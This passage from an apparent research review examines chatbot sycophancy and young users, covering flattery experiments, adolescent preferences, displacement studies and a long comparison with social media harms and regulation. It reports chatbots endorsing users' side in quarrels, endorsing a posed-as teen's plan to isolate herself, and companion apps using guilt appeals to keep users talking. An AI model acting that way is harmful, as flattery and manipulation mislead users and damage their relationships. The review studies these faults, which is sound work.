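In the five main experiments, the team made the neutral chatbot by having a model write an ordinary reply and then remove any validating or affirming language. This probably removed some acknowledgement of feelings along with the endorsement of actions. The flattering chatbot may therefore have seemed more understanding partly because it recognised that people were upset, which is not sycophancy. The *Science* experiment avoids this problem because both of its chatbots had instructions to be empathic.

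*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also compares flattery with no conversation at all. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the *Science* experiments cannot show whether people would have been better off without AI. They gave 1,510 American adults a series of decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much of it to share with a stranger. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more flattering one or went straight to their choice.

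The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than they did without a conversation. The more flattering chatbot had a smaller effect, which was not statistically different from having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected AI advice to drive people further apart.

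Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn something from the chatbot even when it slants the arguments in their favour, and that people discount the flattery they have come to expect. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further towards each other in their views than those who used it less.

Their participants also found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with the preferences in the *Science* experiments. People seem to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that condemns them, but they don't want endless agreement.

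| What researchers compared flattery with | What the comparison can show | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disapproval (Cheng and colleagues) | Whether it matters which side a chatbot takes | People felt more in the right and were less willing to make repairs |
| Neutral replies (the experiment with 1,099 people) | Whether affirmation adds anything to a reply that takes no side | No rise in blame or loss of perspective-taking after one conversation |
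| No conversation (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Whether people would be better off not asking | Ordinary chatbots drew opposite-leaning people together, and extra flattery weakened this |

The decisions in the last comparison are very different from a quarrel between friends. A chatbot knows things about investments that most users don't, so even slanted advice can teach them something, but all it knows about Ella is what the girl has told it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but their moral decisions mostly concerned money and strangers, and nobody had to face an angry friend afterwards.

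The most useful comparison for a teenager after a quarrel depends on what the chatbot replaces. The *Science* results, which compare flattery with disapproval, suggest that she loses something if she would otherwise have talked to a friend who thinks she was wrong. If she would otherwise have brooded alone, the better comparison is with no conversation, which no experiment described here has tested for a real quarrel.

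### What the experiments leave open

None of these experiments measured whether anyone made up with another person. Cheng and colleagues asked whether people thought they should apologise, but many who think so never do, and others feel wronged at first and apologise later. The messages participants wrote are closer to real behaviour, but they were about imaginary quarrels and nobody received them. The real conflicts were in the past, so some participants may already have apologised or lost touch with the other person. A better test would follow people through an ongoing quarrel and ask both sides a few weeks later what happened.

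The experiments were also short. Dana Calacci, an outside researcher, told Scientific American that the *Science* paper covered only brief interactions and that its results might be a lower limit. The effects could grow if people use a flattering AI for years or, as Conlon and Schwardmann would expect, shrink as people learn to discount its praise. Three weeks is too short to show which is right, and much shorter than the years in which children learn to handle disagreement.

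Most of the experiments with flattering chatbots used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, even those that researchers ran in 2026. Researchers instructed the chatbot to flatter, so the results don't depend on how flattering current models are by default. A newer model might still produce different results if its flattery were more persuasive, for example because it argued the user's case more skilfully or drew on earlier conversations. The decision experiment, however, used GPT-5.2 in half of its conversations, and the choice of model did not explain its results.

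In a reaction published by Science Media Centre España, an expert called the evidence in the *Science* paper solid but wanted tests on other kinds of people. All the participants were American adults, including those who played the 15-year-old in the dilemma about the aunt, and the researchers recruited most of them through a website that pays people to take part in studies. The study doesn't show whether children and adolescents would respond in the same way.

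## What is known about young users themselves

So far, researchers have studied which chatbots young people like, when children ask a chatbot about other people, and what heavy users report about their lives. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned children or adolescents to a more or less flattering chatbot. Researchers could run one without exposing anyone to extra flattery by comparing an ordinary chatbot with one that asks about the other person's side of a conflict.

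### The appeal of a warm chatbot

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and had them read two short conversations in random order. In both, a student tells a chatbot that the rest of a project group ignored the student's ideas. One chatbot used a relational style, with phrases such as "I've got your back no matter what happens". The other used what the researchers call a transparent style, mentioning that AI has no feelings and describing what many students go through instead of expressing its own concern.

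In the study, 66.8% of the adolescents said they would rather use the relational chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one, and the rest liked both equally. Parents were more cautious, but 53.4% of them also chose the relational chatbot, while 28.8% chose the transparent one. These figures exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither. Among all 284 adolescents, about 60% chose the relational chatbot, and nearly one in ten did not want to talk to either.

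On scales from 1 to 5, the adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30) and emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83), and they trusted it slightly more (3.95 against 3.64). Kim and colleagues report that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness (4.29 against 3.88) was not statistically significant after adjusting for their background. But that difference was larger than the one in trust, so many adolescents may well have found the relational chatbot more helpful too.

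The study tests warmth rather than sycophancy, because both chatbots gave constructive advice, encouraging the student to tell the group how it felt to be ignored. A sycophantic chatbot might have called the others jealous and advised the student to do the project alone. But the conversations differed in more than warmth. The relational chatbot praised the student more strongly ("super brave"), and only the transparent one suggested that groups sometimes overlook good ideas without meaning to. Some adolescents may have preferred the relational chatbot because it never mentioned the group's side.

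Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents rated their family relationships about half a standard deviation lower. They also had poorer peer relationships than adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Depression did not differ significantly. Each of these links was weak, with preference explaining about 3% to 5% of the differences between adolescents. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot.

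An anxious adolescent may find "I'm always here to listen to you" more comforting than a relaxed one does, and a boy who argues with his parents may want a listener elsewhere. Liking a conversation that someone else had with a chatbot is very different from depending on one. The sample was also unusual, since 58% of these adolescents had used an AI companion app, compared with 8% of the 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 whom eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed in early 2026 for *Talking to machines*.

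Even so, the preference gives companies a reason to make chatbots for teenagers warmer. This could accidentally make the chatbots more sycophantic, as happened when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer.

### ChatGPT or a parent?

Younger children seem willing to ask a chatbot what other people are thinking. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden, which Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues published in September 2026. The 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds each heard 21 questions and chose whether to ask a parent, who was waiting in a nearby room with a phone, or ChatGPT, which spoke through a tablet. Only the one they chose would reply.

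There were seven questions of each kind, and the researchers scored the choices from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always ChatGPT). The table shows the average scores as the share of questions for which children chose ChatGPT.

| Kind of question | Example | Age 6 | Age 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | How far it is to the moon | 66% | 65% |
| Other people | What it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing | 70% | 70% |
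| The child's own life | The child's first word as a baby | 31% | 20% |

The Uppsala children's preference for a machine on factual questions fits the findings of the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), which reports that children by the age of 7 say they would rather get facts from a smart device than from a parent, teacher or friend. The Uppsala children also treated questions about other people much like questions about the moon, and the small difference between the two was not statistically significant.

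About 70% of the six-year-olds and 94% of the eight-year-olds said ChatGPT could make mistakes, but only one eight-year-old in 35 thought a parent knew more than ChatGPT about things in general. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

That distinction makes the result hard to apply to quarrels. A question like "Was I mean to Ella?" is partly about another person and partly about the child's own life. These children mostly took questions about other people to ChatGPT and questions about their own lives to a parent. Surveys suggest that children would usually ask an adult about a quarrel, since most say they would take personal problems to a trusted adult first.

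The children may also have chosen ChatGPT because they had just spent about five minutes chatting with it, because it was a novelty, or because they could ask their parents anything on the way home. They all came from one Swedish university city, and nobody asked them why they chose as they did. The experiment measured whom the children asked, but not whether the answers changed how they treated anyone.

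Astor and colleagues suggest that if children often ask AI about thoughts and feelings, it could influence the language in which they learn to understand others. This need not be harmful. A chatbot that explains that a staring classmate might be shy, curious or annoyed offers something like the discussions in the theory-of-mind training programmes. A general question about why someone might stare also leaves little room for flattery, because the child hasn't taken a position. There is more room for it when an older child gives her own account of a quarrel and asks whether she was right.

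### Posing as a teenager

Researchers can study how chatbots treat minors without involving real minors, by posing as them. Clark posed as a depressed girl, and most of the chatbots he tried endorsed her plan to isolate herself. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in which adults posed as teenagers with mental health problems. The chatbots mostly responded well to explicit mentions of suicide in short exchanges, but they missed subtler warning signs and did worse as conversations went on. Missing a warning sign is a different failure from taking the user's side, although a chatbot that accepts whatever a teenager tells it is prone to both.

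In July 2025, the British online safety charity Internet Matters announced that it had tested ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI by posing as two fictional children. Its full report, *Me, myself & AI* (2025), raises the concern that children use chatbots for emotional reasons, including friendship.

Testers usually have their fictional teenagers say something alarming, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary conversations about friends. The results also date quickly, and companies have already replaced the models tested. The tests cannot show what a real teenager would have done after reading a bad reply.

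None of this shows whether chatbots flatter minors more or less than they flatter adults. They might flatter minors less because companies train them to be careful with young users, or more because they learn from human writing, and people tend to encourage the young. A simple test would be to send a chatbot the same accounts of quarrels, once as a 14-year-old and once as a 40-year-old, and compare how often it takes the writer's side.

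### Do chatbots replace people?

Displacement is time or disclosure given to a chatbot that would otherwise have gone to people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and followed up with 439 of them over about a year. All the participants were adults, aged 18 to 90, with an average age of 30.

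People who used the service intensively at the start were more likely to be using it a year later, and they tended to confide in chatbots more. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number who described the relationship as some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as support for displacement.

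The links were weak, however. People whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and a standard deviation less time with others went with well-being about 0.15 standard deviations lower. Multiplied together, these figures imply that displacement could explain a drop in well-being of between 0.02 and 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small for anyone to notice.

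Even this small association may not be an effect of chatbots. The researchers measured time with other people only once, in the same survey as later chatbot use and well-being, so the order of events is unknown. A man whose friends have moved away, for example, may turn to Character.AI because he is already alone. Heavy use at the start predicted lower well-being a year later only through continued heavy use, so cause and effect are uncertain there too.

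About 63% of the participants dropped out, mostly because they no longer used the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used Character.AI less intensively. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but no adjustment can fully make up for so many missing people. The researchers also did not measure how much the chatbots flattered participants.

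De Freitas (2026) reviews research on companion apps in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* and considers the evidence on displacement weak, partly because even the strongest studies had no comparison group without AI. The three-week trial of flattering chatbots included such a group, and the adults in the trial did not withdraw from other people.

Much of the evidence on teenagers' dependence on chatbots comes from what they write online. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged were probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. Some posts described comfort, a chance to try out identities, or practice for difficult conversations. Others described emotional dependence, trouble at school, and chatbots replacing friends. Some users felt guilt or grief over a chatbot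 even though they knew it was artificial.

De Freitas suggests that the guilt comes partly from emotional appeals that companion chatbots make when people try to leave. An audit of five major companion platforms found such appeals on all of them, including "I exist solely for you, remember?" A teenager may then stay partly to look after the chatbot. De Freitas thinks adolescents could be especially vulnerable because their social sensitivity develops faster than their impulse control, but the evidence that the appeals keep people talking comes from a general sample rather than from adolescents. The appeals are also a separate fault from sycophancy, so a company could remove one and leave the other.

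The posts give an idea of what dependence is like, but they can't show how common it is. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, then instructed the model to favour passages about dependence, loneliness and difficulty stopping. Teenagers who chat briefly and then move on to other activities had little chance of appearing. In a check of 1,000 posts, the researchers' labels matched about 95% of the model's attributions to teenagers, but nobody could verify the writers' real ages.

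Such posts also can't show cause. A girl who writes that a chatbot ruined her friendships can't know how they would have gone without it, and a reader can't tell whether she started using it because her friendships were already failing. The same is true of posts that credit a chatbot with saving someone's social life.

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) used posts from more general Reddit forums, 1,489 from communities for teenagers and 139 from communities for parents. All the posts were about AI companions or social uses of other chatbots, so the percentages describe what people chose to discuss, not how many teenagers have a problem.

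| What the posts mention | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Sexual content as a risk | 6% | 47% |

Berkane and colleagues think the two groups differ because parents see only part of their children's chatbot use. Hours of chatting at night are easy to notice, and sexual messages stand out when a parent reads the log. A child's complaint to a chatbot about a fight with a friend does not stand out in the same way. If this is right, parents are most likely to miss the conversations in which a chatbot might take their child's side against someone else. Berkane and colleagues had not planned to count sycophancy or displacement as risks but added both after finding them in the posts.

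### What young people gain

Some young people have nobody except a chatbot they feel able to confide in. Quartz's *Kids are turning to AI for friendship* reports that 15% of children in the Internet Matters survey would rather talk to a chatbot than to a real person, and that the share is higher among vulnerable children. Internet Matters lists a non-judgemental space to ask questions among the benefits of chatbots. A 13-year-old who thinks he may be gay, and whose parents mock gay people, might tell a chatbot first. How much that helps him in the long run probably depends on whether it also leads him to a person he can trust.

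The evidence on loneliness is better, but it comes mostly from adults and students. De Freitas reports, partly from his own experiments, that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube. The relief continued over a week of daily conversations but didn't grow. In a six-week trial, college students who used a chatbot designed for well-being felt better afterward, and more connected to their university, than students without one.

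In another study, participants who texted a randomly assigned peer every day became less lonely than those who texted a chatbot. De Freitas notes that the human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have helped them. An isolated teenager might therefore do best texting a stranger of the same age, but often only a chatbot is available at 11 at night.

Rehearsal may be the benefit most relevant to conflict. De Freitas reports that 18% of American teenagers in the 2025 Common Sense Media survey had used AI companions to practise social interactions. The girl who left Ella out of the group chat could ask a chatbot to play Ella, try out an apology and find a better way to begin. She might then go to school less frightened, which would count against the concern that chatbots encourage avoidance. There is little evidence so far on whether such rehearsals improve the real conversation.

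Most of these benefits don't require sycophancy, and it would spoil some of them. If the chatbot playing Ella forgives everything at once, the girl won't be prepared for the real Ella to cry or walk away. A boy who confesses something shameful needs a reply that shows no disgust, but he doesn't need to be told he did nothing wrong. De Freitas attributes the relief from loneliness mainly to feeling heard, which a chatbot can provide by acknowledging feelings without endorsing actions.

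Flattery may still add some comfort. Adults felt more supported by a flattering chatbot than by a neutral one, though probably not only because of the flattery. If some of that comfort comes from being told they were right, a lonely teenager would find a less flattering chatbot slightly less comforting, but that would be worth accepting if it kept her from losing a friend.

### Do the adult results apply to minors?

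Flattery might affect a 13-year-old more strongly than an adult, or the same effect might do her more harm. These two possibilities are supported by different arguments.

Adolescents are highly sensitive to what their peers think of them, as Kim and colleagues point out. A chatbot's approval doesn't improve their standing with classmates, so this sensitivity would make its flattery more powerful only if they treated the chatbot as something like a friend. At a workshop described in the University of Oulu's *Does your child have a friend who is an AI?*, many Finnish children aged 10 to 12 called AI a friend and said they felt attached to it. Children have had one-sided friendships with toys and television characters for decades, but conversational AI answers them straight away, as Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* notes.

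Caring so much about peers could protect other adolescents. If Ella and three other friends are angry about the group chat, the girl will probably care more about their opinion than about a chatbot's. The main risk would then be conversations with the chatbot that keep her from finding out what they think.

Inexperience is a better reason to expect a stronger effect on young users. An adult who hears from a chatbot that a friend "will never change" may remember friends who did, but a 12-year-old has fewer past quarrels to draw on. She may also understand less about why chatbots agree with people. But experience did little to protect the adults in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, even when they knew that an AI had written the advice. A teenager's lack of experience may therefore not make a large difference.

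Brain research has added little here so far. Dolan (2026), in *Brain scans suggest first graders don't engage their control networks like adults*, reports a small imaging study in which six-year-olds talking to ChatGPT did not yet coordinate the brain's control networks as adults did. The researchers concluded that children need adult guidance when they use chatbots. That may be good advice, but brain activity in six-year-olds does not show how a 14-year-old responds when a chatbot flatters them about a quarrel.

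The argument from habits is about how long an effect lasts. Someone who learns at 13 to consult a chatbot instead of facing a friend may still do so at 25. This is plausible and would be the most serious kind of harm, but testing it would require following the same young people for years. School also makes the habit harder to keep. An adult can stop answering a friend's calls and never see her again, but the girl will be in the same classroom as Ella the next morning. Unless the girl avoids Ella all term, she will have many chances to discover that the chatbot was wrong.

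The adult results are a reason to be cautious about predicting large effects in young users. In the three-week trial, flattery lowered satisfaction with real-life social interactions by only about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, so even twice that effect in teenagers would be small. The effect on how right people felt in a quarrel was larger, but it may have come partly from the use of a disapproving chatbot as the comparison.

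Most young people also have friends who can contradict a chatbot. Those friends offer less protection when the chatbot's advice is about a quarrel with one of them, or when the young person tells no one about the advice. About 7% of respondents in Gallup's survey reported no strong in-person friendship, which would be about 70 pupils in a school of 1,000.

The three-week trial raises a further doubt about who is at risk, because flattery did not affect adults with weak social networks more strongly than others. This is compatible with the finding by Kim and colleagues that adolescents with poorer relationships prefer a warm chatbot, since people can want more warmth without reacting more strongly to each flattering reply. Suppose an isolated boy and a popular boy respond in the same way to each reply, but the isolated boy consults a chatbot five times a week and the popular boy once a month.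 The isolated boy gets about 20 times as much flattery. If the effects add up, he is in far more danger, but a trial that gives everyone 12 conversations would not detect the difference.

The adult findings probably apply best to 16- and 17-year-olds who ask about a quarrel. Teenagers of that age reason about other people almost as adults do, and nothing in the research on young users suggests that a flattering reply would make them less sure of themselves. The findings are a poor guide to six-year-olds, who ask different questions. Flattery probably affects children aged about 11 to 14 in the same direction as adults, but the evidence doesn't show whether the effect is weaker or stronger.

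## The comparison with social media

A long-term study of children could show whether flattery changes how they handle quarrels, but nobody will have such results soon. Many people therefore draw a comparison with social media, the last technology that spread quickly among the young. Companies designed it to hold people's attention, and children started using it before anyone knew how it would affect them. It harmed some of them, and governments acted late. Flattering chatbots are also meant to please their users, and they too have reached children before their effects are known, so these people argue that companies and lawmakers should act sooner this time.

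Belli (2026), who co-founded the team that studied the ethics of Twitter's algorithms, draws this parallel in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. Prinstein (2025), a psychologist, told a US Senate committee that lawmakers do not need to wait for long-term studies, because decades of research on adolescents already point to the most urgent risks of AI. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics quoted in ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026), thinks society "had it all backwards" with social media by releasing it first and looking for harm afterwards.

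The comparison with social media can't show that flattery from chatbots harms children. Chatbots could follow the history of social media in every other respect and still do no harm. At most, the comparison shows that companies and governments would be slow to respond if chatbots did cause harm. Even that depends on how social media affected young people, which researchers still dispute.

### Do chatbots compete for attention?

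A social media feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to watch, like or comment on them. Autoplay and infinite scroll remove the points where someone might stop. Platforms get most of their money from advertising, so they earn more when users scroll for longer.

The link between time spent and revenue is weaker for general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their flattery comes from training on people's ratings of single replies, rather than on how long people stay online. Many users pay a flat subscription or nothing, and every reply uses computing power that the company pays for, so a teenager who chats all night may lose it money. But OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and advertising would bring OpenAI's incentives closer to Instagram's.

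*Friend or Tool*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that friendliness drives engagement and revenue for chatbots just as it does on social media. It cites the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when users found the new model's tone muted and complained so much that OpenAI partly restored the previous model within 24 hours. This shows that a company can lose customers by making a chatbot less friendly, though users may have missed the old model's warmth rather than its flattery.

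Companion apps resemble social media more closely than general chatbots do, since some of them make emotional appeals when a user tries to leave. The premise that the company wants more of a child's time is only partly true of general chatbots. But a company can produce a flattering chatbot without that motive if it trains the chatbot to give answers that users approve of.

### Are companies and governments late again?

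Chatbots have certainly spread ahead of the research, since many children already use them while the experiments on flattery have tested adults.

AI companies have responded faster than social media companies did, according to ABC News, which suggests that the scrutiny of social media may have prompted them to act sooner. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and introduced special accounts for teenagers in 2024. OpenAI introduced its teen accounts in August 2026, about four years after launching ChatGPT, though that is still most of the time a student spends in secondary school. The accounts ban romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user.

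Chatbots can also have safety features without having been shown to be safe. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for the state's lawmakers, notes that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing. It compares them with social media, where policy lagged even as evidence of individual harms grew, but it also warns of the risk that lawmakers will adopt untested solutions.

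### How much harm did social media do?

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes the best-known case for serious harm in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that between about 2010 and 2015, smartphones and social media replaced much of the time children had spent playing and meeting friends, and harmed their sleep and attention. In a large American survey, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 8% in 2010 to about 16% in 2019. Haidt thinks social media is a major cause of this increase, particularly for girls.

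Timing alone is weak evidence, so the dispute is largely about whether children who use more social media are worse off. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being, or a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that the analysis had lumped boys with girls and television with Instagram. They put the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at about 0.15 to 0.20.

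The difference between the two figures matters, even though both sound small. Suppose that 10% of girls are depressed, that symptoms follow a bell curve, and that the whole correlation is due to social media. With a correlation of 0.17, about 13% of girls who use social media one standard deviation more than average would be depressed, compared with 7% of girls who use it one standard deviation less than average. With a correlation of 0.06, the figures would be 11% and 9%.

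Social media probably does not explain the whole correlation, however, since unhappy children may also go online more. The psychologist Candice Odgers made this objection in a review of Haidt's book in *Nature*. She said in a later talk, quoted by *New study* in the newsletter technosapiens, that she wants technology companies held accountable but does not consider social media the major driver of mental health problems for the vast majority of adolescents. The psychologist who writes the newsletter is more open to age limits than Odgers but agrees that the effects are probably smaller than headlines suggest.

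Most reviews are closer to Odgers's view than to Haidt's. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The committee also described harms and benefits to individuals and called for industry standards and better access to data. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that even reviews of reviews have found only small associations. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026) argues that the risk depends more on how vulnerable an adolescent is and what she sees than on how many hours she spends online.

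Experiments can separate cause from effect, but most have tested adults. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Those who gave up Facebook felt 0.06 standard deviations better than people who left it for only one week, and those who gave up Instagram felt 0.04 better. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Haidt's collaborators objected that some of the experiments lasted a day or less, too short for people to get over missing their phones.

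A Danish trial with children found a much larger effect. In *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents* (2024), Jesper Schmidt-Persson and colleagues asked 89 families either to carry on as usual or to cut recreational screen use to three hours a week for two weeks. Afterwards, children in the families asked to cut back had fewer emotional and social difficulties than the others, a difference of about half a standard deviation. But the parents who rated the children knew which group their family was in, and the limit covered television and games as well as social media.

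Facebook reached American colleges one at a time. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this staggered rollout to compare students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers. Unlike most experiments, this design captures the effect of a student's whole peer group gaining access at about the same time.

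Social media has probably harmed some young people, although the claim that it caused most of the rise in teenage depression goes beyond the evidence. The case for acting early on chatbots requires only that some young people were harmed, but the size of the harm affects how much of a burden a precaution should impose. A small average harm would hardly justify shutting every teenager out of chatbots, but it could easily justify making a company check how often its chatbot flatters.

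The dispute over social media's effects on young people has gone on for well over a decade. It is hard to settle partly because few young people now go without social media, which leaves researchers with a small comparison group. The same difficulty will arise if chatbots become as common, which is a good reason to run randomised studies of chatbot flattery soon.

### What the company documents and trials established

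Some of the evidence came from thousands of pages of internal Meta documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to journalists and American authorities in 2021. One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure came from girls who already had body image issues, 32% of whom said that Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who struggled said that Instagram helped than said that it hurt. The survey relied on the girls' own views of what made them feel worse, which are weak evidence of the cause.

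A court filing that became public in November 2025 described a stronger study. In 2020 Meta had arranged for people to stop using Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The company ended the project and later said its method was flawed. The criticism is fair, because the study was short and its participants knew what they were giving up, but other researchers could not assess that criticism because Meta had not published the study.

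The lawsuits have cost Meta a great deal of money but have produced few findings of fact. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) lists most of the outcomes:

- In March 2026, in the first case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million.
- The next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district due for trial settled with all the companies.
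- In August, Meta agreed to pay nearly every US state and territory up to $18 billion and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), which reported the announcement, gave a figure of $17 billion and 47 states.
- In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty, which it plans to appeal. The jury in that case had found that Meta misled users about privacy and hate speech, so the penalty is not evidence about teenagers' mental health.

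A second Los Angeles trial began in late October, with two teenagers who said they started using YouTube as early as age 3 and other platforms at around 9. They blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had all settled by 30 October. Snap followed within days, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026), so the jury never gave a verdict. Thousands of other lawsuits continue.

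The March verdict is therefore the main finding on harm in the Los Angeles cases. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury determined Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July.

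A verdict like this can be right even if Odgers is also right. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence had contributed substantially to one woman's problems, while researchers estimate an average effect across millions of people. A product can seriously harm a few teenagers, help some others, do nothing to most, and still have an average effect close to zero, and the same could be true of flattering chatbots.

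### What the social media laws have achieved

Lawmakers have tried three main approaches: making platforms safer by default, keeping younger children off them, and banning particular features.

Britain pioneered design rules for children's online services with its Age Appropriate Design Code, which companies have had to follow since September 2021. The code covers services that children are likely to use, including those meant for adults. It requires strong privacy settings by default and prohibits companies from nudging children to weaken them. Around that time, Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s, and YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s. Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the British data regulator, counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024, peaking in 2021. The code probably caused many of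 them, but nobody has shown that they made children happier or safer. California passed a similar law in 2022, but a federal judge blocked it the next year on free-speech grounds.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions*, an editorial in the medical journal *eClinicalMedicine*, describes the research behind the law. A study for the government had found that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, about 70% had seen harmful content and about 14% had experienced grooming. These figures don't measure how much of this harm an age limit would prevent.

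The limit has changed children's behaviour very little so far. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports eSafety's first results. Between December and March, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share who used social media, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most of those who had accounts before the limit kept them or opened new ones. Reuters' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026) reports that most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often as before, and that their parents knew less about it.

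An independent study found much the same. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents before the limit and three months after it began. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) summarises the results:

- More than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms.
- About two-thirds of the adolescents had met some kind of age check, most often a request to state their age or provide a photo.
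- Between 15% and 19% used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% used someone else's.
- Daily use stayed the same at ages 12 to 13, fell slightly at 14 to 15 and rose among those over 16.

Use rose among older teenagers, whom the law doesn't cover, so it might also have risen among 14- and 15-year-olds without the law. If so, the law had a slightly larger effect than the raw figures show.

The Australian government said in June that platforms had removed more than 5 million accounts belonging to under-16s, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). But Australia has only about 2 million children aged 10 to 15, so many of those accounts must have been duplicates or long abandoned.

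The government blames the platforms and plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. Hutchinson's *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the government would sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The platforms' weak age checks explain much of the result, so the early figures don't prove that an age limit can't work. eSafety (2026) also stresses that its findings describe a single moment three months in.

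Nobody yet knows whether the limit has improved children's mental health. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston et al., 2026) will measure their mental health four times, but even its results may be hard to interpret. If most children still use social media and their mental health doesn't change, that could be because social media was harmless or because the law barely reduced its use.

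Some people feared that Australian children would turn to AI chatbots once they lost their social media accounts. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that eSafety found no statistically significant change in children's chatbot use. However, this was a weak test because so few children had stopped using social media.

California took the third approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that prohibits social media platforms from using addictive features for under-16s (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law is too recent to have results. Like the British code, it changes the product instead of excluding children. That makes it a closer model for rules about flattery, which several states have begun to write.

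### Where the comparison fails

Chatbots differ from social media in ways that matter for flattery, and the differences do not all point in the same direction.

| How a chatbot differs | What this does to the risk |
| --- | --- |
| It answers one person in private | Raises it, because nobody else can object to bad advice |
| It replies to the child's own account of a quarrel | Raises it, because the flattery concerns a decision she is about to make |
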